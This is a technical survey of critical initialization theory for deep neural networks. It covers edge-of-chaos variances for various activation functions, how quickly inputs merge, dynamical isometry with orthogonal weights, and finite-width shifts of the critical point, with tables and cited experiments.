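For a function made of two straight lines that meet at zero, the calculation is exact at every signal size. Let the slope be a for positive z and b for negative z. Half of a Gaussian's values are positive and half are negative, so

E[φ²] = Aq and E[φ′²] = A, with A = (a² + b²)/2.

The signal size therefore follows q_(ℓ+1) = σ_w²Aq_ℓ + σ_b², and both susceptibilities equal σ_w²A. Setting them to 1 gives σ_w² = 1/A. The recursion then becomes q_(ℓ+1) = q_ℓ + σ_b², which has a fixed point only if σ_b² = 0.

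For ReLU the slopes are 1 and 0, so A = 1/2 and σ_w² = 2. Leaky ReLU has a small slope α for negative numbers instead of zero, which gives

σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²).

With α = 0.01 this is 1.9998, and with α = 0.25 it is 1.88. At α = 1 the function is a straight line, so the formula gives 1, the same value as for a deep linear network.

These functions are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. As a result, every signal size is a fixed point when σ_w² = 1/A. The edge of chaos is a single point in the plane of variances, rather than a line as it is for tanh. Each point on the tanh line has only one fixed signal size.

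A small bias variance is tolerable. With σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.05, a ReLU signal grows by 0.05 per layer, or by 5 over a hundred layers. Roberts and Yaida call such settings semi-critical because the growth is linear rather than exponential.

### Tanh, erf and sine

Smooth functions with φ(0) = 0 and a nonzero slope at zero have a critical fixed point at signal size zero. These functions approximately multiply small signals by φ′(0), so the critical setting is σ_w² = 1/φ′(0)² with no bias. This gives σ_w² = 1 for tanh and sine, and π/4 for erf.

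What happens near zero depends on how the function bends. Write s1, s2 and s3 for its first three derivatives at zero, so that φ(z) ≈ s1z + s2z²/2 + s3z³/6. Squaring this, averaging over a Gaussian of variance q and multiplying by σ_w² = 1/s1² gives

q_(ℓ+1) ≈ q_ℓ + a1q_ℓ², with a1 = s3/s1 + (3/4)(s2/s1)².

If a1 is negative, the signal shrinks towards zero. To find how fast, take the reciprocal of both sides. To leading order,

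1/q_(ℓ+1) ≈ 1/q_ℓ − a1,

so the reciprocal of the signal size increases by the same amount in each layer, and at large depth q_ℓ ≈ 1/(−a1ℓ). For tanh s1 = 1, s2 = 0 and s3 = −2, so a1 = −2, which gives the familiar 1/(2ℓ) decay. The erf network has the same a1 and decays at the same rate. For sine a1 is −1, and the size falls like 1/ℓ.

Roberts and Yaida group these functions into one universality class, the physics term for systems that behave alike at criticality despite different details. After many layers, the leading behaviour depends only on the functions' first three derivatives at zero. For odd functions such as tanh, erf and sine, small squared distances between inputs of equal size also fall like 1/ℓ. The distances shrink in proportion to the signals, so the angle between two such inputs stays the same to leading order.

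### GELU and SWISH

GELU and SWISH are smooth functions similar to ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z, and SWISH multiplies it by the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both are zero at z = 0 with slope 1/2, so they have a critical point at signal size zero with σ_w² = 4. This critical point is useless in practice because a1 is positive (6/π for GELU and 3/4 for SWISH), which makes small signals grow. Once the signals are large, both functions behave almost like ReLU, for which σ_w² = 4 doubles the signal size in every layer.

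The graphs of both functions dip below zero for negative z and bend both towards and away from the axis, so φφ″ can average to zero at a positive size too. Roberts and Yaida find these critical points:

| Function | q* | σ_w² | σ_b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | (3 + √17)/2 ≈ 3.56 | 1.983 | 0.173 |
| SWISH | 14.3 | 1.988 | 0.555 |

They call these fixed points half-stable because they attract signals on one side and repel them on the other. The GELU fixed point attracts larger signals and repels smaller ones, and the SWISH fixed point does the reverse. They conclude that both functions are inferior to ReLU and recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function.

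The defect seems to matter little, judging by the textbook's own numbers. Near the GELU fixed point, one layer changes a deviation Δ by only about 0.00014Δ². Signals that drift away from it don't go far, because an attracting fixed point lies nearby, at about 3.2 for GELU and 14.5 for SWISH. A GELU signal that starts at size 1 grows to 1.016 in the next layer and continues slowly towards 3.2, so it stays of order one at any depth. The textbook's ranking comes from an argument about random networks, not from a comparison of trained ones.

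### What fails for sigmoid and softplus

The sigmoid passes step 1 of the algorithm at signal size zero but fails step 4. Its value at zero is 1/2 and its slope is 1/4, so step 3 requires a bias variance of −(0.5/0.25)² = −4. The constant 1/2 that every neuron passes on acts as an extra bias, and only a negative bias variance could cancel it.

The sigmoid's small slope also shrinks gradients. Since φ′ never exceeds 1/4, χ1 is at most σ_w²/16, so with σ_w² = 1 each layer reduces the mean-square gradient at least 16-fold. A sigmoid network needs a σ_w² of about 100 or more to reach χ1 = 1, and even then it doesn't satisfy the other condition. Subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid fixes this by giving (1/2)tanh(z/2), which is critical at σ_w² = 16 with no bias.

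Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is another smooth version of ReLU. The function and its second derivative are positive everywhere, so φφ″ is positive and χ∥ is greater than χ1 at every signal size. If a designer sets χ1 to 1 to preserve gradients, χ∥ is greater than 1 and the signal size moves away from its fixed point.

Sources disagree on whether subtracting a constant can fix softplus too. Sundberg and Furnstahl (2025), in *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, say that subtracting log 2 lets the function be tuned to criticality, because the shifted function is zero at z = 0 and has a nonzero slope there. These two properties guarantee a critical fixed point at size zero, but they don't make it stable. For shifted softplus, a1 is 3/16, so signals grow away from zero, and Roberts and Yaida conclude that the function can't be fixed.

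Hayou and colleagues trained 200-layer networks with shifted softplus and reached 10 per cent accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. This failure may come from using the wrong setting rather than from the problem the textbook predicts, which is that signals explode. They give the critical setting as (σ_b, σ_w) = (0, 1/2), but shifted softplus has a slope of 1/2 at zero, which requires σ_w = 2. Signals die out at the setting they print, and they do attribute the failure to a vanishing signal size.

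### How the older rules compare

Three older rules are still in common use, all with zero initial biases. Besides the rules of Glorot and Bengio and of Kaiming He, there is one that bears Yann LeCun's name. It gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs, so σ_w² = 1. The critical points to compare them with are:

| Activation function | σ_w² | σ_b² | Signal size at the fixed point |
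|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | any |
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | any |
| Leaky ReLU | 2/(1 + α²) | 0 | any |
| Tanh, sine | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erf | 0.785 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 0.173 | 3.56 |
| SWISH | 1.988 | 0.555 | 14.3 |
| Sigmoid, softplus | none | none | none |

For ReLU, He's rule gives exactly the critical variances. As Hayou and colleagues point out, Kaiming He and colleagues wanted only to keep the variance constant and did not study correlations. Their rule also meets the second condition because the two susceptibilities of a scale-invariant function are always equal.

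LeCun's rule is critical for tanh, and so is Glorot and Bengio's for layers of equal width. When the width changes between layers, Glorot and Bengio's compromise between the forward and backward signals moves σ_w² away from its critical value of 1. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs gets σ_w² = 1.33.

The damage from using a rule with the wrong activation function varies widely. An erf network with σ_w² = 1 and no bias is slightly chaotic, with χ1 ≈ 1.017, so a hundred layers amplify the mean-square gradient only about fivefold. He's rule does more damage to a GELU network. Its σ_w² = 2 is within one per cent of the critical 1.983, but it omits the critical bias variance of 0.173. Without that bias, a signal of size 1 falls to about 0.03 in ten layers and then roughly halves in each further layer. As the signal shrinks, GELU stops resembling ReLU and acts like a straight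 line of slope 1/2, for which σ_w² = 2 is half the critical value.

### Mixing tanh and SWISH neurons

Tanh networks shrink small signals at their critical point for size zero, while SWISH networks amplify them at theirs. Lesser and Chowdhury combine the two functions so that these effects cancel. They permanently assign each neuron SWISH with probability p and tanh otherwise. In a wide layer, the average of φ² is p times the SWISH average plus 1 − p times the tanh average. If every neuron instead applied a weighted sum of both functions, squaring the sum would add a cross term and make the average nonlinear in p.

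For small q, the tanh average is q − 2q² and the SWISH average is q/4 + (3/16)q². The q² terms cancel when

(3/16)p = 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91. At this p the critical weight variance is 35/11 ≈ 3.2. With fewer SWISH neurons the signal shrinks with depth, and with more it grows. Mixing tanh with ReLU produces no such transition, because the ReLU average has no q² term to offset the one from tanh. Even a few tanh neurons make the signal decay.

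Lesser and Chowdhury simulated 20-layer networks of width 500 on random inputs with mean square 1. The signal size stayed level at p ≈ 0.83, where both susceptibilities were also close to 1. With a mean square of 0.05 the critical fraction was about 0.89, closer to the small-signal prediction. Larger signals therefore need fewer SWISH neurons. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its formula and simulations agree on fewer.)

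The paper describes the critical mixture as statistically scale-invariant, like ReLU but smooth. The shift in p shows that the mixture is only approximately scale-invariant. A ReLU network preserves inputs of every size with the same weights, but a mixture that preserves signals of size 1 does not quite preserve much smaller ones.

Calibrating the method requires no labels or training. One passes a batch of inputs through random networks with different values of p and chooses the value at which the signal size changes least with depth. This gave p ≈ 0.8 for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

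In trained networks, an intermediate p also gave the best test accuracy on both datasets, although the optimum was further from 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST. This is weak evidence for the benefits of criticality, because the networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and Lesser and Chowdhury note that shallow networks are less sensitive to p. Having two kinds of neuron may help for other reasons. The paper argues, for example, that the mixture makes it harder for a network to memorize wrong labels.

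### A test on nuclear binding energies

Sundberg and Furnstahl tested the textbook's prescription on networks that take the numbers of protons and neutrons in an atomic nucleus and predict its binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart.

They first measured the variance of the output over many random initializations, using networks of width 240 and various depths. With ReLU and no bias, the variance stayed constant at σ_w² = 2, exploded at 3 and vanished at 1, in close agreement with the recursion. With softplus, it grew exponentially at σ_w² = 3 and roughly linearly at 2, and approached a constant at 1. That constant is a stable fixed point but not a critical one, because χ∥ is below 1 there and χ1 is even smaller.

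They then trained ReLU and tanh networks of width 100 with one, two, four or eight hidden layers, using SGD. Some networks had both critical variances and learning rates scaled according to the textbook's theory, some had only the critical variances, and some had neither. The networks with both reached the lowest loss at every depth except one hidden layer. ReLU networks with critical variances improved with depth, while those without them stopped improving beyond two hidden layers.

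The advantage disappeared when the networks were trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter to the recent size of its gradients, instead of SGD. Networks with critical and non-critical variances both reached a typical error of about 1.2 MeV (million electronvolts), compared with 1.9 MeV for the best critical network trained with SGD. Adam can compensate for gradients that are too small or too large, which is probably enough in a network of at most eight layers. But it can't recover differences between inputs that the forward pass has erased, so much deeper networks may still need critical variances.

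## Why do some critical networks train better than others?

Critical variances slow the loss of differences between inputs but usually don't stop it. Correlations between inputs still drift towards 1, at a speed that depends on the activation function and the position along the edge of chaos. The distribution of the weights also matters, because weights with the right variance can still stretch some directions far more than others.

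### How fast inputs merge

The expansion of the correlation recursion that led to the curvature rule also gives the speed of the drift. With χ1 = 1 and χ2 = σ_w² E[φ″²], the decorrelation ε = 1 − c follows

ε_next ≈ ε − κε², with κ = q*χ2/2.

Here κ no longer stands for curvature. The reciprocal of ε grows by a constant κ per layer, so ε approaches 1/(κℓ). The reciprocal of the signal size also grows by a constant amount per layer at the critical point.

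The erf network with q* = 0.5 has κ = 1/6. For a pair of inputs that starts at ε = 0.5, the rule predicts ε = 0.054 after a hundred layers, and the full recursion gives 0.057.

This expansion fails for ReLU. Its second derivative is infinite at the kink, which makes χ2 infinite too. Hayou and colleagues use the exact recursion at σ_w² = 2 instead. If θ is the angle between the two signals, so that c = cos θ, the recursion is

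cos θ_next = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

For small angles the bracket is about θ³/3 and ε is about θ²/2, which gives

ε_next ≈ ε − (2√2/(3π)) ε^(3/2).

Now 1/√ε grows by a constant amount per layer, √2/(3π) ≈ 0.15, and ε approaches 9π²/(2ℓ²). The full recursions give these values of ε:

| Layers passed | Erf, q* = 0.5 | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.0035 |
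| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.00004 |

After a thousand layers, the two signals typically differ by about 11 per cent of their size in the erf network and about 1 per cent in the ReLU network.

Hayou and colleagues tested whether smooth functions also train better. They initialized networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons at the edge of chaos, trained them with SGD, and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs. Besides ReLU and tanh, they used ELU, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope has no jump at zero, so its ε follows the slower 1/ℓ law.

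| Activation function | MNIST, 10 epochs | MNIST, 100 epochs | CIFAR-10, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8% | 93.6% | 36.6% |
| Tanh | 89.8% | 97.2% | 44.1% |
| ELU | 96.1% | 97.6% | 45.8% |

Another table in the paper lists 47.8 per cent for ELU on CIFAR-10. The ranking fits the theory, although the three functions differ in more than smoothness. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are below the 55 per cent that Schoenholz and colleagues reported with a different set-up. Slower merging made 200 layers less harmful, but there is no sign that the extra depth helped.

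### Choosing a position on the edge

For erf, the formula for κ on the edge of chaos simplifies to

κ = 2q*²/(1 + 4q*),

so inputs merge more slowly when the signal is small and each layer acts almost linearly. The drawback is that the whole network is then nearly linear too, and κ measures this effect as well. On the edge, each layer adds 6κ to the square of the number of turns that a circle of inputs makes, so after n layers the circle makes √(1 + 6κn) turns.

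The table shows four positions on the erf edge. The last two columns give the state after a hundred layers, for a pair that starts at ε = 0.5 and for a circle.

| σ_w² | q* | κ | ε | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.860 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 0.929 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 1.360 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.057 | 10 |
| 2.356 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 23 |

One layer changes the correlation by at most κ, so L layers change it by at most κL. Hayou and colleagues recommend a position where κ is about 1/L, which keeps the total change moderate without making the network almost linear. For a hundred-layer erf network, this gives a signal size of about 0.08 and a σ_w² of about 0.90.

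For tanh, their rule predicts a best σ_b of 0.071 at 30 layers and 0.022 at 200. This is close to the 0.08 and 0.02 they found by searching over trained networks, although the search tried no value below 0.02. The rule assumes infinite width, and random errors in narrower networks give a separate reason to prefer some positions over others.

At the far end of the edge, tanh neurons saturate. Most of their activations are close to −1 or 1, where the slope is nearly zero. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* estimates where this begins from how evenly the activations spread between −1 and 1. For pre-activations of variance q, the relative entropy between a uniform distribution and the actual one is

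½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2.

It is smallest, and the spread is most even, at a signal size of q = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. On the edge of chaos, the signal has this size when σ_w² = 2.00 and σ_b² = 0.104.

This estimate is fairly close to σ_w² ≈ 2.5, where accuracy began to fall in the paper's 100-layer tanh networks at a typical learning rate. On MNIST, all values of σ_w² between the nearly linear region and 2 worked equally well, and accuracy fell sharply further out. With smaller learning rates, the fall began at values of σ_w² up to ten times the estimate. Saturated networks can therefore learn, but they need smaller steps and more time. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell more gradually.

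Two further experiments support saturation as the cause and show the limits of that explanation. Networks with 40 layers of SWISH neurons, whose output keeps growing for large positive inputs, showed no such decline for σ_w² between about 2 and 3.4. Tanh networks with 300 layers all trained badly away from the edge, whether or not their activations were evenly spread.

### Straightening the activation function

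A ReLU network can't slow the merging by moving along the edge, because its edge is a single point and its correlation recursion is the same at every signal size. But a designer can make the function itself straighter. For leaky ReLU with slope α for negative numbers, the same calculation at the critical σ_w² gives

ε_next ≈ ε − ((1 − α)²/(1 + α²)) × (2√2/(3π)) ε^(3/2).

With a slope of α = 0.5, inputs merge five times more slowly than with ReLU. After a hundred layers, a pair that starts at ε = 0.5 has an ε of about 0.05 with α = 0.5 and 0.31 with α = 0.8. The designer can therefore choose an α closer to 1 for a deeper network, so that each layer is closer to linear.

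Activation shaping means changing the activation function so that a deep network trains better. Hayou and colleagues suggested looking for functions with a small κ everywhere on the edge of chaos. They also tested z + ½ tanh z, a partly straightened tanh, which did better than many alternatives. In 2021 James Martens and colleagues introduced a systematic version called Deep Kernel Shaping, which rescales and shifts an activation function based on the whole network's architecture. A year later Guodong Zhang, Aleksandar Botev and James Martens adapted the approach to leaky ReLU and called it tailored activation transformation. Both methods are meant to train deep networks without residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

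### Why an average stretch of one is not enough

The condition χ1 = 1 also doesn't determine how evenly a network scales gradients in different directions. The singular values of the whole network's input-output Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Their mean square is χ1^L, so on the edge of chaos it is 1 at any depth. But a few very large singular values and many tiny ones can have the same mean square as a set of values that all equal 1.

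Gaussian weights produce exactly this imbalance. In a wide linear network with σ_w² = 1, each new layer leaves the mean square of the singular values at 1 but adds 1 to the mean of their fourth powers. After L layers, the variance of the squared singular values is therefore L. As Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) show in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, the largest squared singular value is

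(L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L,

or about 273 for a hundred layers, while most of the others crowd towards zero. An error signal that points in one of the shrinking directions barely reaches the early layers.

Orthogonal weights avoid the problem in a linear network. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. With σ_w = 1, every singular value of the network is therefore exactly 1, a property called dynamical isometry. One can generate such weights by drawing a Gaussian matrix and making its columns perpendicular and of equal length.

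The effect on learning is easiest to see along one direction that all the layers treat alike. If each of L layers multiplies that direction by a, the network multiplies it by u = a^L. Let the correct factor be s. For small steps on the squared error, u changes at a rate proportional to

L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u).

If u starts at 1, the rate is proportional to L. The learning rate must shrink like 1/L to keep training stable, so the two effects cancel and the number of steps doesn't depend on depth. If u starts near zero, as it does in most directions with Gaussian weights, learning is very slow at first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, found depth-independent learning times for random orthogonal weights but not for scaled Gaussian ones. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep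 Linear Networks* (2020) proves the advantage of orthogonal weights for linear networks.

An activation function adds a spread of its own, because its slope differs from neuron to neuron. On the edge of chaos, each layer adds

E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1

to the variance of the squared singular values, and Gaussian weights add another 1. After a hundred layers the variance is:

| Network on the edge of chaos | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
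|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0 |
| Erf, q* = 0.05 | 101 | 1.4 |
| Erf, q* = 0.5 | 134 | 34 |
| ReLU | 200 | 100 |

A small signal keeps the slopes of erf nearly equal, so an erf network with orthogonal weights and a small q* comes close to dynamical isometry. With ReLU, half of the slopes are zero at every signal size. Pennington and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks can't achieve dynamical isometry, and that networks with S-shaped activation functions can, but only with orthogonal weights.

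Pennington and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with networks of 200 layers and 400 neurons per layer. They used ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and tanh with σ_w² = 1.05 or 2, and tried each with Gaussian and orthogonal weights. Networks learned faster when the largest singular value of their input-output Jacobian was closer to 1 at initialization, and the ranking was the same for several training methods. They report that networks with dynamical isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than those without it.

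Comparing Gaussian with orthogonal weights isolates the effect of the singular values better than comparing the tanh settings does. Wide networks with either kind of weights follow the same recursions for signal size and correlation, whereas in the tanh comparison, a smaller σ_w² also slows the merging of inputs.

### Ten thousand layers

In 2018 researchers used orthogonal initial weights to train convolutional tanh networks with up to 10,000 layers, without residual connections or batch normalization. When the random weights in a convolutional filter have the same variance at every position, each layer averages over neighbouring parts of the image, and the differences between those parts fade with depth. To prevent this, the researchers started with an orthogonal matrix at the centre of the filter and zeros everywhere else.

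The 10,000-layer network reached 99 per cent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10, and it needed about as many epochs as a 1,250-layer network. At 4,000 layers on MNIST, a network with orthogonal weights reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10,000 steps, while one with Gaussian weights of the same variance was still below 60 per cent after 90,000 steps.

Adding layers beyond the first tens or hundreds did not improve accuracy. A 50-layer network that kept more of the image's resolution reached 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, roughly matching the best result then known for a tanh network. The experiment showed that initialization alone can make extremely deep networks trainable, but it gave practitioners little reason to use such depth in a plain network.

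### Keeping correlations at any depth

More recent work returns to the end of the edge, the critical point where the signal size falls towards zero. In the erf network at this point, two inputs of equal size q follow

c_next = arcsin(ac)/arcsin(a), with a = 2q/(1 + 2q).

When the signal size q is small, each layer lowers the correlation c between two inputs by about (2/3)q²c(1 − c²). Since q falls like 1/(2ℓ) with depth ℓ, these changes fall like 1/ℓ², and their sum stays finite even over infinitely many layers. Criticality therefore does stop the loss of information at this one point. For example, a pair that starts with signal size 0.5 and correlation 0.5 still has a correlation of about 0.46 at infinite depth.

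Combette and colleagues derive this result for bounded activation functions whose second derivative is zero at the origin, such as tanh and sine. If that derivative is nonzero, each layer changes c by an amount proportional to q(1 − c)(1 − 2c). These changes shrink only as 1/ℓ, so their sum diverges and the original correlation is lost. Under their formula, the correlation between distinct inputs tends to 1/2, although they describe the outcome as all inputs collapsing onto the same output, which would require a correlation of 1.

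Even for tanh and sine, very large inputs lose much of their correlation, because the signal passes through more layers before it becomes small enough for the network to act almost linearly. Combette and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing the inputs.

The price of the shrinking signal is that gradients shrink too. At layer ℓ, χ1 is about 1 − 1/ℓ, and the product of these factors over L layers falls like 1/L. This rules out dynamical isometry at the critical point, even with orthogonal weights. It does little harm to learning in the theory, because the decay of the gradients cancels in the neural tangent kernel, which governs the training of very wide networks. For two inputs with final correlation c, layer ℓ contributes a forward covariance of about c/(Aℓ), where A is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh. The backward pass multiplies this by ℓ/L. Every deep layer therefore contributes about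 c/(AL), and the L layers together contribute c/A. (Both functions have σ_w² = 1 at their critical point. Other functions need a further division by σ_w².)

The kernel is therefore proportional to the matrix of output correlations, which is close to the matrix of input correlations when the inputs are of moderate size. Such a network learns fastest along the directions in which its training data vary most.

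Combette and colleagues checked these predictions on randomly initialized networks, mostly with sine as the activation function. They measured the kernel in networks of up to 1,024 layers and 1,024 neurons per layer. With orthogonal weights, the kernel's average closely followed the output correlation. With Gaussian weights, random fluctuations grew with depth and disrupted the match. They also tested the predicted values of A by comparing sine and tanh networks with 128 layers. None of these experiments involved training, so the connection to learning rests on the infinite-width theory.

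The result matters most for sine networks, which engineers use to represent an image or a physical field as a function of its coordinates. According to Combette and colleagues, the original recipe for these networks, SIREN, starts them in the chaotic phase, while PyTorch's default settings start them in the ordered phase. An earlier paper by the same researchers proposed critical variances instead and reported better performance on a range of tasks. It is still unclear how much nonlinearity such a network should keep, since a network that preserves every correlation can't create similarities that its inputs lack.

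## What changes when layers have finite width?

The critical variances are exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a layer of N neurons, an average over the neurons differs from its expected value by a relative amount of order 1/√N. These errors compound from layer to layer, and once the depth is comparable to the width, the size of the signal can be far from the infinite-width prediction.

### Depth divided by width

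The deep linear network is again the simplest case. With σ_w² = 1 and Gaussian weights, a layer of width N multiplies the squared length of a signal by the average of N squared standard Gaussians, which has mean 1 and variance 2/N. The logarithm of this factor has a mean of about −1/N, because a factor slightly below 1 lowers the logarithm more than a factor equally far above 1 raises it. Over L layers, the sum of the logarithms has a mean of about −L/N and a variance of about 2L/N, so both depend only on the ratio of depth to width.

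Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of this result that includes ReLU networks and non-Gaussian weights. At σ_w² = 2, a ReLU network multiplies the squared length of a small change in its input by approximately e^X, apart from a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Here X is Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

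β = 5 Σ 1/n_ℓ

and n_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ. (The shape of the weight distribution adds only a small term from the first layer.) With equal widths, β is 5L/N, which gives:

| L/N | Typical factor | Middle half of networks | Mean factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 to 1.13 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.48 to 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0008 to 0.06 | 1 |

A network of width 1,000 falls in the first row at ten layers and the second row at a hundred. The order of the limits therefore matters. Every network preserves lengths if the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, as the infinite-width theory predicts, but almost every network shrinks them to zero if the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width. Hanin and Nica let both grow together so that the ratio of depth to width stays finite.

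Roberts and Yaida use the same ratio as the small parameter of their finite-width theory. The infinite-width result is the leading term, and the first correction is of order L/N. In *Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Networks*, Grzejdziak, Loog and Tax report that the gap between the variance measured on a finite data set and the theoretical variance grows with depth.

### Typical networks and the mean

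The last column of the table stays at 1 while almost every network shrinks its signals. Caesar explains this with an example in which each layer multiplies a squared distance by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean over many networks stays the same at any depth. But most networks draw the two factors about equally often, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so the distance in a typical network falls by one per cent every two layers. After 1,000 layers it is 0.7 per cent of its original value. The distance has grown in only about 5 per cent of the networks, and these keep the mean at 1.

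The typical value here is the exponential of the average logarithm, which is close to the median. It matters more than the mean when training a single network. LeCun's rule preserves the mean square of the signal in linear networks, and He's rule does the same in ReLU networks, so the typical signal shrinks in both. Keeping the typical size constant requires σ_w² ≈ 1 + 1/N in a linear network and σ_w² ≈ 2e^(5/(2N)) in a ReLU network, which is 2.08 at width 64. Caesar notes that several researchers have derived such corrections but that practitioners have not adopted them.

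### Does the edge of chaos move?

By the same reasoning, the typical distance between two inputs should shrink on the infinite-width edge of chaos, and the true edge should lie at a larger weight variance. However, calculations and simulations have given conflicting results on this.

In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) used methods from quantum field theory to calculate finite-width corrections. These methods apply even though the network is not quantum, because they calculate small departures from a Gaussian theory, and a network of large but finite width is such a departure. Grosvenor and Jefferson found that finite width changes the depth over which information can travel but, contrary to their expectation, does not appear to move the critical point. They warn that this conclusion "should however be regarded with skepticism", because their theory breaks down at the critical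 point itself. Caesar cites a 2026 calculation that also showed no shift at the order considered.

Three groups found in simulations that the transition occurs at a larger weight variance than in the infinite-width limit, and that the difference shrinks as width grows. One group, Ghavasieh and colleagues, studied the signal size in bias-free tanh networks, for which the infinite-width critical variance is 1. To see critical behaviour, they had to raise the variance by 0.03 at width 25 and by 0.001 at width 1,000.

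The boundary between phases is also less sharp in a single network than in the theory. In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D’Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent two random inputs through 1,000 layers of erf neurons and measured their final distance apart for a million combinations of σ_w and σ_b. At width 1,000, fully connected and convolutional networks showed the two phases that mean-field theory predicts. In narrower networks, the boundary between them was fractal, with new detail at every magnification. As s shrinks, the number of squares of side s needed to cover a fractal boundary grows faster than the 1/s rate for a smooth curve.

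D'Inverno and colleagues found a similar boundary for gradients. They sent the gradients of two random losses back through the same network and measured how much the gradients still differed at the first layer. Near the edge, then, a tiny change in the variances can move a particular network from one phase to the other. A formula for the edge's position can only describe the average or typical behavior of networks.

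### The distance as a random walk

Caesar's paper, from November 2026, calculates the shift for a typical network. It follows the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs. With Gaussian weights, one layer changes this logarithm by

s = ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j²],

where η_j is the difference between the two inputs at neuron j, rescaled to have variance 1. At infinite width every step equals ln χ1, so the logarithm changes at a constant rate. At finite width the steps vary from layer to layer, and the logarithm performs a random walk. Its average step, or drift, is

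ln χ1 + a1/N,

and its variance grows by b1/N per layer. The numbers a1 and b1 are Gaussian averages of the activation function and its derivatives.

For the erf network with σ_w² = π√3/4 and q* = 0.5, a1 is the sum of four terms:

- **−1.51 from averaging over neurons.** This is the effect of the logarithm's downward bend, as in the linear network. In general the term is −½(3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1), which is −1 for a linear network and −5/2 for ReLU.
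- **−0.39 from alignment.** By chance, the difference between the inputs points partly along the signal. It is then largest at the neurons with the largest pre-activations, where erf is flattest.
- **+0.12 from a smaller signal.** Fluctuations slightly lower the average signal size, which makes the slopes steeper.
- **+0.10 from a varying signal.** The average slope responds more strongly to a decrease in signal size than to an equal increase.

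The total is −1.68, and Caesar measured −1.69 in simulations of an equivalent network of width 800. At width 64, a hundred layers on the infinite-width edge therefore shrink the typical squared distance by a factor of about 14.

The finite-width edge of chaos is where the drift is zero, so that ln χ1 = −a1/N. Since a1 is negative, χ1 has to be slightly above 1, which requires larger weights. At a fixed bias variance the shift is

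Δσ_w² = −a1 / (N × rate at which ln χ1 grows with σ_w²).

For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, the edge shifts by about 7.9/N, from 1.76 to 1.88 at width 64. For the erf network, the shift is about 5.8/N. Simulations of tanh networks agreed with the formula within statistical error at widths of 256 and above. At width 64, the measured shift was 0.14 rather than the predicted 0.12, and the next term of the expansion explains the difference. With orthogonal weights, which remove part of the randomness by preserving lengths, the shift was about a quarter as large.

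Without biases the shift is much larger. Just above σ_w² = 1, ln χ1 for tanh grows only as (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so the edge moves by an amount of order 1/√N, to σ_w² ≈ 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256. The typical signal stops decaying to zero at a lower value, σ_w² ≈ 1 + 1/N. Between these two values, a bias-free tanh network of width 64 preserves its signals but typically still merges nearby inputs, even though infinite-width theory places it in the chaotic phase.

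### Why the calculations and simulations disagreed

After many layers, the logarithm of the distance is roughly Gaussian, so the mean distance grows at a rate equal to the logarithm's drift per layer plus half its variance per layer. On the infinite-width edge, this rate is (a1 + b1/2)/N. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, a1 is −1.68 and b1 is 3.99, so the mean distance grows at a rate of about 0.32/N while the typical distance shrinks at a rate of 1.68/N. Preserving the mean distance therefore requires a weight variance below the infinite-width edge, and preserving the typical distance requires one above it.

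The field-theory calculations concern averages over networks, while the simulations follow single networks. Caesar also explains why the calculations found no shift in either direction. They expand in powers of depth over width, ℓ/N, and to first order a growth factor of e^(cℓ/N) is 1 + cℓ/N. At moderate depth, this looks like a small correction to the size of the signal. It is recognizable as a shift of the critical point only when the depth is comparable to the width, and the first few terms of the series are no longer enough there. This convincingly explains how the calculations could miss a shift, although Grosvenor and Jefferson studied the signal of a single input rather than the distance between two.

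The mean behaves differently for inputs that are not close together. In tanh networks on the infinite-width edge, the mean decorrelation of two such inputs falls faster than the recursion predicts, and the typical decorrelation falls even faster. Decorrelation has an upper limit, so a few networks with exceptional growth can't keep the mean at the predicted value.

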